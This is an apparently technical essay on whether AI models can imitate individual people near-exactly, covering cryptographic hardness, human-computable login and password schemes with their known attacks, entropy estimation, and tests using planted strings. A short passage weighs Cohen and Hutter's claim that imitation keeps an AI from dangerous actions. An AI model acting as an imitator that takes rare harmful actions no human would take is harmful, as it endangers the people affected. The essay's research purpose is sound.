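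Testing candidates doesn't help much. If guessing is the best attack on the hash, a predictor that tries a billion inputs saves at most about 30 of the 128 bits.

Yet the total variation distance over the whole text is almost exactly 1. Anyone can recompute the hash of the input and compare. The source's texts always pass this check, while the predictor's texts pass less than once in 10²⁹ attempts, even if the predictor makes a billion guesses for each text.

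If the text contains someone else's challenge and Bob's 128-bit answer, computed with a keyed code, a predictor without the key also loses about 128 bits, with or without private notes. Only someone with the key can recognize a wrong answer.

The same loss per token can have different effects. Suppose the source instead tosses a coin for every token, with 56.65% heads, and the model treats the coin as fair. The loss is again about 0.0128 bits per token. Over 10,000 tosses the source averages 5,665 heads and the model 5,000, each with a standard deviation of about 50, so counting heads distinguishes them almost perfectly. The table compares these errors with two others.

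| Error in a 10,000-token text | Extra bits per token | Total variation distance for the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input after a 128-bit hash | 0.0128 | Almost 1 | The pair fails every check |
| A slight bias missed at every token | 0.0128 | Almost 1 | The overall proportions are a little off |
| A guess at one yes-or-no answer that depends on a hidden key | 0.0001 | 0.5 | Half of the answers are wrong |
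| The hash error, but in only one text in 1,000 | 0.0000128 | 0.001 | One text in 1,000 fails |

Loss per token is thus a poor measure of how much an error matters. The guessed answer adds less than a hundredth as much loss per token as the bias, but it could matter much more if the text is a loan decision. The distance between the distributions over whole texts is a better measure. Rohatgi and colleagues note that for any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a piece of code works, the model's average score is at most the Hellinger distance below the source's. If the distance is small, no such average can differ much between the two. But a large distance may come from a difference that nobody cares about, as with the biased coin.

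Closeness on each text also doesn't guarantee closeness over many texts. In the last row of the table, the distance for a single text is 0.001. Over 1,000 independent texts, the probability of at least one failed check is 63%, so the distance for the whole collection is about 0.63, even though the loss per token is the same.

### Whether rare losses matter

One objection is that such losses are too rare to matter. Most messages contain no codes, and when the imitator gets one wrong, the bank refuses it and someone tries again. Bob could also give the imitator his card, just as he might give it to an assistant, and then it wouldn't need to learn the key. And if nobody involved can check a code, no efficient test will reveal that it is wrong.

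These points are good reasons to discount some of the loss. But codes and signatures can matter even if they are rare in the text, because people use them where an impostor would have something to gain, such as when transferring money or changing an account password. An imitator that gets 9,900 tokens of small talk right but the 100 that authorize a payment wrong has a low average loss and still can't authorize the payment.

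A mistake can also change what happens afterwards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell about an imitator that errs at a rate ε per action in situations the demonstrator normally meets. Over T steps, its error in the situations it creates is bounded only by T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an ε of one in 100,000, that bound is 10, which is uninformative. If the imitator can recover from its mistakes, a better training method reduces the bound to Tε, or 0.01. An imitator of Bob can recover from a refused code if it can enter the code again, but it may not recover from a locked account, since Bob's record might contain no examples of what he does when he is locked out.

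Average loss is particularly insensitive to rare disasters. Suppose Bob would do something terrible on one occasion in a billion, and the model gives it a probability of 1%, which is ten million times higher. If such an occasion comes up once in each 10,000-token text, the extra loss is only 0.0145 bits per text, or about 1.5 millionths of a bit per token. The paper argues that a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people keep devastating events very unlikely.

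It therefore also proves that events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. But the bound weakens very quickly. With the travel agent's numbers, it is informative only for events the agent would cause with probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

Cohen and Hutter judge imitation only by whether it leads to human extinction. A missing key doesn't by itself make extinction more likely, since an imitator that can't produce Bob's codes has less power than Bob. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if no efficient program can imitate people near-exactly, but it would need a weaker premise, that the imitator almost never does dangerous things that no human would do. The hardness theorems neither contradict nor support that premise. A wrong code is already something Bob would never send. It is harmless, but whether the imitator's other mistakes are as harmless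 depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer.

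## Looking for hard parts in human behaviour

People who use computers rely on cryptographic keys every day, and some people have learned to use a secret key in their heads. It is much less clear whether anyone's ordinary talk unintentionally depends on something like a key.

### Text that people make with computers

A product of two large primes, followed by the primes, is easy to write but hard to predict one token at a time. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) against the view that a language model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

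The post's other examples include a hash followed by the text that produced it, the results section of a scientific paper, and the slips people make as they talk, which are harder to predict than to make. In another, someone who has to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that heard the first three words and gave "mongo" a 20% chance would have to know the speaker in extraordinary detail.

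These texts are hard to predict for different reasons. Factoring takes too much computing. The results of an experiment may not follow from the text before them, in which case no amount of computing would predict them. The word "mongo" may come from noise in the speaker's brain, and then an imitator can do just as well by drawing its own word from the same distribution. Only the primes and the hash are hard in the cryptographic sense, and both come from computers.

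The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction means much. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, but a player who ignores the encrypted move still wins a third of the time, and the game is easy in the everyday sense. Christiano also thought that matching GPT-4's performance at predicting text was probably much easier than matching a human's performance at being human.

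Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Brains and models both have limited resources, so he would not expect a model to use much of its capacity to predict made-up words. Yudkowsky answered that his post made a narrower claim, that being human is not enough to solve the task that developers train these models on. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* later made a point similar to Kulveit's, that people predict sense data at the level where models predict tokens.

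Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, pointed out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records list the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor would play superhuman chess whenever its side was listed as the winner. Such texts pose the problem of writing f(X) before X, and people produce them without any cryptography.

Private memory lets a model avoid that problem, since it can choose X first. But ordinary next-token training discourages this strategy, as a commenter explained in the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose a model privately picked a phrase, computed its hash, and then wrote the hash followed by the phrase. Its output would look right, but training scores the model on real pages, where the hash came from someone else's phrase. Each character of a typical hash has 16 possible values, so a model that put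 all its probability on the hash of its own phrase would get the first character wrong 15 times in 16, and each miss would give an infinite loss. Spreading probability evenly gives a loss of only 4 bits per character. Training therefore favours a random hash followed by unrelated text, unless so few phrases are possible that the model can compute all their hashes and divide its probability among them.

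How serious these items are for an imitator depends on whether it starts afresh or takes over from the person. The table assumes an efficient imitator with private memory.

| Text in the record | Starting afresh | Taking over from the person |
|---|---|---|
| A hash, then the text behind it | Easy: choose the text first | Infeasible if the person has published only the hash of an unguessable text |
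| A public key, then signatures | Easy: make a new pair of keys | Infeasible without the person's private key |
| A message encrypted with a friend's public key | Easy | Easy |
| A file encrypted with the person's own secret key | Random bytes will do, unless someone tries to open the file | Infeasible to make a file that the person's key opens |

The infeasible entries are as well established as the cryptography behind them. This candidate is narrow, though, because the person didn't compute any of these items, and the same imitator would succeed if it had access to the person's computer.

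### A login that people carry out by hand

*Secure Human Identification Protocols* (Hopper and Blum, 2001) describes a way for someone without any device to log in while an eavesdropper watches. Hopper and Blum had in mind a traveller who has lost their luggage. The person and the computer share a secret set of k positions among n, and the login goes as follows.

1. The computer shows the person n random bits.

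2. The person counts the 1s at the secret positions and answers 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. With probability η, they deliberately give the wrong answer.

3. After m rounds, the computer accepts the person if at least a share 1 − η of the answers were right.

The eavesdropper ends up with a list of noisy parity examples. A person who picked the secret set at random is therefore a random member of a family that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, except that the set is small enough to memorise. No other unaided human behaviour comes so close to the sources in the hardness theorems. The challenges can also be decimal digits, and the person then adds the digits at the secret positions and gives the last digit of the total.

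Hopper and Blum tested the system on a Coke machine in their department's lounge, giving a free drink to anyone who logged in. The secret was 15 positions out of 200, a login took seven rounds, and η was 1/7. In a week, 54 users made 195 attempts, of which 155 succeeded. A successful login took 166 seconds on average.

Two wrong answers out of seven were enough for rejection, so a user who made no slips but gave wrong answers at random at the prescribed rate would have failed between 22% and 26% of the time, depending on whether the answers were digits or bits. The measured failure rate was 21%, so the 40 failures don't show that people are bad at the arithmetic. The system's weakness is that it is slow. Its users were students and staff of a computer science department.

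The main attack splits the secret in two. The attacker lists every set of about half the secret's 15 positions, with the answers each set would give, then looks for two sets whose combined answers match most of what the person said. This avoids trying all of the roughly 10²² sets of 15 positions. With 200 positions there are about 5.5 × 10¹³ sets of eight, few enough for someone with a large computer to list. In the version with yes-or-no answers, about 180 answers, or 26 logins, contain enough information to identify the secret, so an imitator with a few months of logins could probably learn to answer as these users did. Hopper and Blum calculated that with 19 positions out of 1,000 the same attack would take about 2⁷⁸ steps, but they didn't test whether people can manage a secret of that size.

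The deliberate errors protect a person against an imitator that only watches, but not against one that can choose the challenges. Such an imitator can repeat each challenge several times, take the majority answer to remove the errors, and then find the secret by Gaussian elimination.

Hopper and Blum designed a second protocol that resists this attack. The secret consists of pairs of positions in the challenge, and the person adds up the smaller digit of each pair. The person must also check each challenge for tampering by testing whether its blocks of digits follow a regular pattern. With 900-digit challenges and a secret of 12 pairs, the best attack Hopper and Blum knew took more than 2⁸⁹ steps. A login would take at least 576 additions, or nearly ten minutes at one per second, which they considered impractical.

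They also showed why it is difficult to do much better. People can hold very little in mind while they calculate. If someone carries only a one-digit running total from one step to the next, there are only ten possible totals at the halfway point. An attacker can try all ten and search for the two halves of the secret separately. For protocols of this kind, the attacker never has to guess much more than half of the secret.

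### Passwords worked out in the head

In *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2014) proposed a scheme in which the user memorises a random digit for each of, say, 100 pictures. The computer shows 14 of the pictures, numbered 0 to 13. The user adds the digits for pictures 10 and 11, and the last digit of the sum is the number of the picture to use next. The user adds that picture's digit to the digits for pictures 12 and 13, and answers with the last digit of the total. For example, if pictures 10 and 11 stand for 7 and 5, the sum is 12, so the user looks at picture 2. If picture 2 stands for 4, and pictures 12 and 13 stand for 9 and 3, the total is 16 and the answer is 6.

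Jeremiah Blocki, the first author, memorised 100 pictures in about two hours and needed 7.5 seconds for each answer, so a ten-digit password would take him 75 seconds. These figures come from one motivated expert.

Blocki and colleagues proved that anyone who can predict the answers to new random challenges better than by guessing can also recover most of what the user memorised, or at least much more than chance would allow. They conjectured that no efficient program can do this from fewer than about n^1.5 answers, where n is the number of pictures. For 100 pictures, ignoring constant factors, this is 1,000 answers, or 100 ten-digit passwords. With unlimited computing power, an attacker would need only about as many answers as there are pictures, again ignoring constant factors. Each answer reveals at most as much as one memorised digit, so 100 pictures require at least 100 answers. A record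 of between 100 and 1,000 answers could therefore contain the whole secret without any efficient imitator being able to extract it.

They proved the conjectured limit for statistical algorithms. Gaussian elimination isn't a statistical algorithm, but it would need about n³ answers here. They also ran a general-purpose solver for two and a half days on a desktop computer, and it failed even with 30 pictures and 100 answers. This is weak evidence, because the solver also failed on 100 pictures and 10,000 answers in a variant that adds three pictures after the lookup, where an efficient attack by Gaussian elimination needs at most about that many answers.

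Unlike the outputs of a pseudorandom function, these passwords become easy to learn once a learner has seen enough of them. So a person who used the scheme would be hard to imitate only until their record became long enough.

Other researchers have looked for mental calculations closer to the cryptographic originals. Blum and Vempala's *The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017) proposed a candidate pseudorandom generator that people can run after memorising a table that turns each digit into another digit. The user keeps a running digit. At each step, they replace it according to the table, add the next digit of the seed, and keep the last digit of the sum as the new running digit, writing it down only if it is below 5. To get a longer output, the user makes further passes over selected digits of the seed.

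An attacker who doesn't know which steps produced the output can try every possibility. A ten-digit seed has about 2⁴⁰, or 10¹², possibilities, and each gives a set of linear equations that takes about 1,000 operations to solve. That makes 10¹⁵ operations, which take about three hours at 10¹¹ per second. A 20-digit seed has 2⁸⁰ possibilities, which are too many to try. Blum and Vempala have no proof that the longer version is secure and say only that they hope it is.

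Password schemes that ordinary people can use comfortably are easy to imitate. Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2017), in *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, taught online workers two ways of turning a website's name into a password. In one, the user memorises three words, such as "adjust flight computer", and replaces each letter of the name with the consonant that follows its first appearance in those words, so "a" becomes "d" and "m" becomes "p". Letters that don't appear in the words are all replaced by the same extra letter, and every password ends with the same three characters. The other scheme uses a random table of letters.

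After practice, users took about 25 seconds to work out an eight-character password with the three words and 19 seconds with the table. Over the following month, they got the password right within three tries 91% of the time with the words and 98% with the table, although about 60% of the participants dropped out and many of the others looked up their secret. An observer needs to see only three or four passwords from the three-word scheme, or about seven from the table, to have a good chance of predicting the next one. The prediction also takes little computing, because each password shows what some of the letters become.

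All these schemes involve the same trade-off. If a calculation takes only a few seconds, an observer can work out its secret from a handful of examples, and calculations that protect the secret for longer take minutes or hours of training. A person has to make a deliberate effort to be hard to imitate in this way, and almost nobody does.

### Ordinary speech and choice

The evidence for and against a hard part in ordinary behaviour is indirect. Nobody has shown that there is one, and it would be difficult to rule out. A researcher who finds no pattern in someone's choices can't conclude that there isn't one, because pseudorandom choices would also appear to have no pattern.

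One argument for hardness starts from private memories. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers roughly a billion bits of learned information. For a secret of that size, Hirahara and Nanashima's guarantee requires about 10¹² messages with ε = δ = 0.1. Someone who sends 100 messages a day for 50 years sends fewer than two million, too few for the guarantee to apply to a whole memory.

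Private memories severely limit near-exact imitation, but because data is missing, not because the computation is hard. If you never told anyone what your grandmother called you, no imitator can answer a cousin who asks, however much computing it has. If you once mentioned the name in an email, the imitator only has to look it up. An intermediate case would be a memory that affects many of your choices, where those choices determine the memory but no efficient program can work it out from them. That would be a hard part, but there is no good example of one.

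A second argument is that the brain does far more computation than is visible in its output. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. A person typing 60 words a minute produces about six characters a second. Encrypting one block with AES takes a few tens of thousands of logic operations, so the brain has ample capacity to compute a pseudorandom function between its inputs and outputs.

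The brain may not use its capacity this way. Neurons are noisy, and a cipher needs every step to be exact because one wrong bit in the middle scrambles the result. It is also hard to see how learning or evolution would arrive at a cipher gradually, since a partial one has no use. Conscious calculation is slow, as the 166-second logins show, and Blum and Vempala found that people can use only two or three items of short-term memory while doing it. That slowness doesn't limit unconscious processes such as vision, so it is only partial evidence.

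The circumstances behind a habit also tend to be predictive individually. Noisy parity is hard to learn because no single position, or small group of positions, helps predict the label. By contrast, if someone goes running when it is dry, when they slept well and when it is the weekend, each circumstance makes a run more likely on its own, so a learner can find them one by one. When two friends take turns paying for dinner, who pays next does depend on the parity of the number of past dinners, but a learner can predict it from who paid last time. To be hard in the cryptographic sense, a habit would have to depend on many circumstances jointly without any one of them being predictive alone.

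People also predict one another from modest amounts of data. In 1951 Claude Shannon had someone guess a printed passage one letter at a time, and the reader got 89 of 129 characters right on the first try. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader knows the previous 100 letters, compared with 4.7 bits for random letters. A child who hears 10,000 words a day hears about 37 million in ten years, and learns the language from them. If the brain is an efficient learner, whatever people learn about each other is efficiently learnable. But this argument covers only what people manage to predict, and a stranger who guesses most of your letters may still miss the choices peculiar to you.

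The best place to look for a hidden generator is where people try to be unpredictable, but they are poor at it. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a simple machine that played matching pennies against people, guessing whether they would choose heads or tails. It won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53%, more than six standard deviations above chance. In 2012 Marc-André Schulz and colleagues had 20 people write down sequences of 300 digits from 1 to 9, as randomly as they could. A program that looked at the previous seven digits predicted the next one correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 11% by chance, and 46% of the time for the most predictable person.

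If people had easy access to a good pseudorandom generator in their heads, they would presumably have used it here. But the program was still wrong 73% of the time, and the experiment doesn't show where the remaining unpredictability comes from. If it is noise, an imitator can generate its own noise and have no excess loss. If it comes from a hidden calculation, an efficient imitator would have a large excess loss, but only someone who knew the calculation could notice, and for made-up digits probably nobody knows it.

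Some ordinary texts also have the f(X)-before-X structure, without any secret. A crossword setter chooses the answer and then writes the clue, and a comedian may think of the punchline first. A next-token predictor has to output the clue before the answer. But people solve crosswords, so going from clue to answer takes moderate effort at most.

### The argument from physical efficiency

If the brain is a physical process that some fast program can simulate, a person's behaviour is efficiently samplable. It then belongs to the family in the 1994 theorem, on which no efficient learner is guaranteed to succeed. This doesn't show that human behaviour is itself hard to learn, because the family also contains distributions that are easy to learn.

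The family includes things that are easy to learn, such as a coin that always lands heads or a traffic light, so belonging to it doesn't make a person hard to learn. The proof shows that members with random keys are hard to learn. To apply it to a person, someone would have to show that the person's behaviour depends on something that works like a random key.

A brain is unlikely to contain a hidden key, though we can't rule it out. One could expect a program that large to contain at least one, because it has room for so many. But brains are not programs picked at random. People share most of their genes and much of their upbringing, and they talk in order to be understood, which favours behaviour that others can predict.

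"Efficient" also fits a single person badly, because it describes how running time grows with input length, and a brain has only one size. Blum and Vempala gave up the distinction between polynomial and exponential time for this reason. They note that people may never handle inputs longer than about 25 symbols in their heads, and that for every length x up to 25 the exponential 10^(x/10) is smaller than the linear 10(x + 10) (about 316 against 350 at x = 25). They instead count exact steps and limit the attacker to 10²⁴. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, simulating 80 years of one brain would exceed that limit, taking about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A program that is fast by the theorem's definition can therefore still need a very large amount of computation.

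### Grading the candidates

The grades below are for an imitator that learns from a record without access to the person's devices or notes.

| Candidate | Is it computationally hard to imitate? | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Codes, signatures and files that need the person's own key | Almost certainly | The cipher is secure and the key isn't in the record |
| A hash or a product of primes, written before its source | Almost certainly for a predictor without private memory; otherwise only when continuing the person's own | The source is unguessable |
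| Login by noisy parity, 19 positions of 1,000 | Probably | No better attack exists, and people can actually do it |
| Login by noisy parity, 15 positions of 200 | Probably not today | The record contains a few dozen logins |
| Passwords from 100 memorised pictures | Probably, up to about 1,000 answers | An unproved conjecture |
| Passwords from three memorised words | No | The record contains about four passwords |
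| Sequences invented to look random | Probably not | The unpredictable part is noise |
| Private memories | No, but often impossible for lack of data | Whether the memory appears in the record |
| Ordinary speech and choice | Probably not | Indirect evidence only |

The last grade is the least certain, because a hard part in ordinary behaviour would be almost impossible to detect from outside. The most convincing evidence for one would be if programs found no pattern in a long record of someone's choices, but a short fact about the person made those choices predictable.

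## Testing a trained model that is said to imitate near-exactly

A claim of near-exact imitation usually comes with a trained model and its measured loss on text it hasn't seen. The claim depends only on how much that loss exceeds the entropy of the person's text. Because the entropy is unknown, the measured loss doesn't show how large the excess is.

### Why a judge can't simply measure the entropy

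Excess loss is never negative, so every measured loss is an upper bound on the source's entropy. Showing that a model is close to the true distribution also requires a lower bound on that entropy. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method gives a good lower bound for every source that can be sampled quickly.

A pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits has an output with at most 128 bits of entropy, while a million fair coin tosses have a million bits. No efficient program can tell the two apart, so an efficient program that estimates entropy from samples must give almost the same distribution of answers for both. For at least one of them, its estimate is therefore wrong by about half a million bits at least half the time.

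Having the source's program doesn't always make its entropy easy to work out. Suppose a version of the Hidden Coin source uses a fair coin and a multiplier y that passes the quick check but may be a square. It outputs x² modulo N for heads and y·x² modulo N for tails. If y is a square, every output is a square; otherwise there are twice as many equally likely outputs, so the entropy is exactly one bit higher. With N = 21, the possible outputs are 1, 4 and 16 when y is 4, and 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and 20 when y is 20. Anyone who could work out the entropy to within less than half a bit could therefore tell whether y is a square, which the quadratic residuosity assumption rules out.

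Another approach is to estimate entropy from the shortest fast description of many samples. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) proves that, for fast sources whose possible outputs are all equally likely, the description's length per sample approaches the entropy as the samples accumulate. Length here is measured by KT, which counts both a program's size and its running time. But a fast way to compute KT would break pseudorandom generators, because their outputs have short, fast descriptions and random strings do not.

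Longer records don't remove the problem either. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) compares two measures of the information per symbol in an endless sequence. One is based on the length of the shortest fast program that prints the sequence, and the other on the winnings of efficient gamblers who bet on each next symbol. If one-way functions exist, some fast source produces sequences on which the two measures differ by a fixed amount. An efficient predictor's loss on such a source stays above the true rate however long the sequence gets.

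### Comparing samples directly

A judge could ignore the entropy and compare the model's output with the person's. A judge with unlimited computing power would still need enough samples.

Suppose a source picks one of 10,000 messages at random, and a model picks only from 5,000 of them, so the total variation distance is 0.5. A judge who doesn't know which 5,000 has to look for repeats. A set of 300 samples contains 44,850 pairs, so the judge expects about 4.5 repeated pairs from the source and 9 from the model. A set of 30 samples contains only 435 pairs, and probably no repeats from either. In general, checking samples against a known list of N equally likely outcomes takes about √N/ε² samples to detect a distance of ε. If the judge has only samples from the source and the model, the number grows as N^(2/3), as Siu-On Chan and colleagues proved in 2014.

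If Bob's replies are 100 letters long and carry one bit per letter, there are about N = 2¹⁰⁰ typical replies. The square root of N is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and at 100 replies a day Bob would need 31 billion years to write that many. Estimating the entropy from samples alone takes even more, roughly N/log N.

These are worst-case figures for a judge who doesn't know how the model might differ. Someone who suspects that the model uses too many commas can check with a few hundred messages. But a claim of near-exact imitation covers every possible difference, including those nobody thought to look for.

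### Measured losses from 1951 to 2026

Shannon's 1951 guessing experiment was also an attempt to find a lower bound on the entropy of English. He recorded how often a reader's first, second or third guess at the next letter was right. If the guesser always names letters in order of their true probability, these frequencies give both an upper and a lower bound on the entropy. For example, if the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%, the entropy is between 0.4 and 0.72 bits per letter.

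The lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser. A reader who missed a pattern would need more guesses, which would raise both bounds and could put the lower one above the true entropy. Shannon's 0.6 bits per letter is therefore an estimate. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reanalyzed the same data and argued that the entropy per letter keeps shrinking toward zero, roughly as one over the square root of the text's length.

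Language models have extended Shannon's game to much longer texts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four models with one to eight billion parameters. On web text, the loss was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, but it kept falling up to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off. On poetry it did seem to level off. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that, with larger models, more distant text helps at every length measured, and each doubling of the context reduces the loss by a roughly constant fraction of the previous doubling's reduction. If that fraction were 0.8, all further doublings together would reduce the loss five times as much as the next one. This kind of extrapolation estimates the models' loss with unlimited context, which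 is still only an upper bound on the entropy.

A model's own probabilities for each token also give an estimate of the entropy. For three of the four models, Scheibner and colleagues found that this estimate agreed closely with the actual loss when the context was long. They caution that the agreement may have explanations other than a good approximation to the true distribution. For example, if a model assigns probability 1/2 to each bit value in a pseudorandom string, its entropy estimate and its actual loss are both 1 bit per bit, even though the true entropy per bit is close to zero.

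The most detailed record of losses comes from OpenAI. Pachocki published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to argue that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. The losses are given as log-perplexity, the average next-token loss in nats (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

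*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored nearly the same. The fall in 2026 shows that some of the remaining loss was predictable, though in December 2025 an observer could reasonably have taken it for randomness in the code that no model could predict.

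It also doesn't show how much of the present loss is predictable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list an unknown floor on the loss among the difficulties that Pachocki himself names. At the 2026 rate of decline, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years, so the decline must slow before then. The loss may stop above the entropy of the code, because an efficient predictor can't get below the next-bit pseudoentropy, which can be higher.

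The size of the recent fall is also uncertain. OpenAI's test sample is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact, and that newer models may do better on code because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of code matters, using the base models behind 19 openly available systems. He used only text newer than any model's training data and corrected for differences in tokenization. Losses on code, web text and a mixture of other data correlated strongly, so the choice of code probably matters little. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve for Anthropic's models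 that also falls over time.

A newer model can provide a test that distinguishes an older model's output from real text. Suppose the older model's loss on real code is 0.80 nats per token and the newer model's is 0.76, using the same tokens. The newer model then saves about 58 bits per thousand tokens. We can compute this saving for any text. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a text sampled from the older model shows a saving of 20 bits or more is at most one in a million. If most real texts show a saving of more than 20 bits, the older model's total variation distance from the source is above one half, and computing the saving is an efficient test that detects the difference. It's possible that no one had such a test before the newer model existed.

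### Predicting individual people

The largest test of how well a model predicts people's choices was done on Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, wrote them out as text, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on them. They held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment, and Centaur's average loss on those people's choices was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the models psychologists had built for each task.

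So the psychologists' models had a loss at least 0.12 nats per choice higher than necessary. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.44 nats comes from people's own randomness. Researchers at Zhejiang University later replaced the questions in some tasks with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur often kept giving the answers that fitted the original task. Its low loss doesn't carry over to instructions unlike those it was trained on.

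Studies of digital twins measure a ceiling on accuracy by asking people the same questions twice. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched 69% of their answers to the General Social Survey, and the participants matched 81% of their own answers two weeks later, a ratio of 0.85. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave a battery of about 500 questions to 2,058 people. Their twins were about 72% accurate, compared with 82% for the people themselves, and the ratio of the two is the 88% often quoted for twins.

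The second round of answers lets us estimate the entropy, which is hopeless for free text. Suppose all the questions had yes-or-no answers, and each person answered independently both times and matched themselves 81% of the time. If every question were equally uncertain, people would give their usual answer about 89% of the time, and each answer would have about 0.49 bits of entropy. If some answers were fixed and the rest were coin tosses, the average would be about 0.38 bits. Other mixtures fall between these two values. A twin that was right 69% of the time, and always gave its chosen answer a 69% probability, would have a log loss of about 0.9 bits per answer. By this calculation, about half of that loss is in excess of the entropy.

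Remembering earlier answers makes people look more consistent than they are, which lowers the entropy estimate, while real changes of opinion raise it. The entropy would also be lower for a predictor given information about the change than for one given only the question. The method works only because each question has few possible answers and can be asked again. It can't be used on Bob's emails, because we can't put him back in the same conversation to write a second one.

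### Planting strings with a known floor

Since the floor for a person is unknown, a judge can add material whose floor is known, and train the model on the mixture.

1. Choose rules of increasing difficulty. For noisy parity, this might mean secret sets of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 positions out of 50, with 10% noise. For keyed functions, it might mean keys of 8, 16 and 128 bits.

2. Insert examples into the person's record in a fixed format, with each bit as a separate token, and hold back fresh examples for the test.

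3. Include strings whose labels are pure coin tosses, as a control.

4. After training, measure the loss on the held-back labels only, and compare it with the entropy.

For noisy parity, a perfect model has an expected loss of 0.469 bits per label, which is the label's entropy, and a model that guesses has a loss of 1 bit. With 10,000 held-back labels, the standard error of the perfect model's average loss is about 0.01 bits, so the two models are easy to distinguish. For the keyed function with 128-bit blocks, the loss is again 128 bits per pair with the key and 256 without it.

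A loss near 1 bit on the largest sets and the longest keys would refute a claim that this kind of training gets close to any source. If the developer claims only to imitate people, the results indicate how complicated a hidden rule has to be before the training misses it, but not whether Bob has such a rule. The judge should also repeat the test with more examples. About 33 examples carry only just enough information to identify three positions out of 50 or 100, but a training run may need far more. If the loss drops with more data, the method had too few examples before.

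Experiments on networks trained on such rules are consistent with this. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on parities of k positions out of n. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. The number of steps before the fall grew as n to a power proportional to k. If that number were nᵏ, then n = 50 would take about 125,000 steps for k = 3 and about 10¹⁷ for k = 10. Until the fall, the loss curve looks just like one for random labels. The same year, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learned sparse parities almost perfectly even with noisy labels, while an older type of recurrent network memorised the noise.

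Other researchers have trained transformers on learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that uses larger numbers. In 2022, Emily Wenger and colleagues recovered secrets with only a few ones among up to 128 positions. In 2023, Cathy Li and colleagues reached 512 positions with up to 63 ones, after heavy preprocessing of the data. Sparse secrets like these are much easier to find than those used in standard encryption schemes.

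With a cipher, a judge can also vary the difficulty, because designers build ciphers from repeated rounds of scrambling. In 2019 Aron Gohr took pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way, encrypted them with the small cipher Speck, and trained neural networks to tell the encrypted pairs from random ones. The networks were right 93% of the time after five rounds, 79% after six, 62% after seven and 51% after eight. The full cipher has 22 rounds. To a judge who had only the results for ten or more rounds, they would look the same as the results of a network that had found every pattern there was to find.

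### Mistakes a judge can make

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Taking a flat loss for the floor | Longer training or a newer model lowers it, or the loss on planted strings stays above their entropy |
| Comparing losses per token between models that split text differently | The ranking changes when the losses are converted to bits per character |
| Letting test material into the training data | The model loses less than 1 bit on labels that are pure coin tosses |
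| Testing the base model when the imitator has had further training | The two give different probabilities to the same real replies |
| Scoring each reply only after a genuine history | Long conversations that the imitator writes by itself drift away from the person's |
| Averaging over the whole record | The loss on payments, refusals or codes alone is far above the average |
| Treating a high match rate as a correct distribution | The twin gives the same answer every time to questions on which the person varies |
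| Rejecting a model because its loss is infinite | One symbol that it never predicts accounts for all of it |
| Trusting people who couldn't tell the two apart | The same people also miss an imitation that someone has spoiled on purpose |

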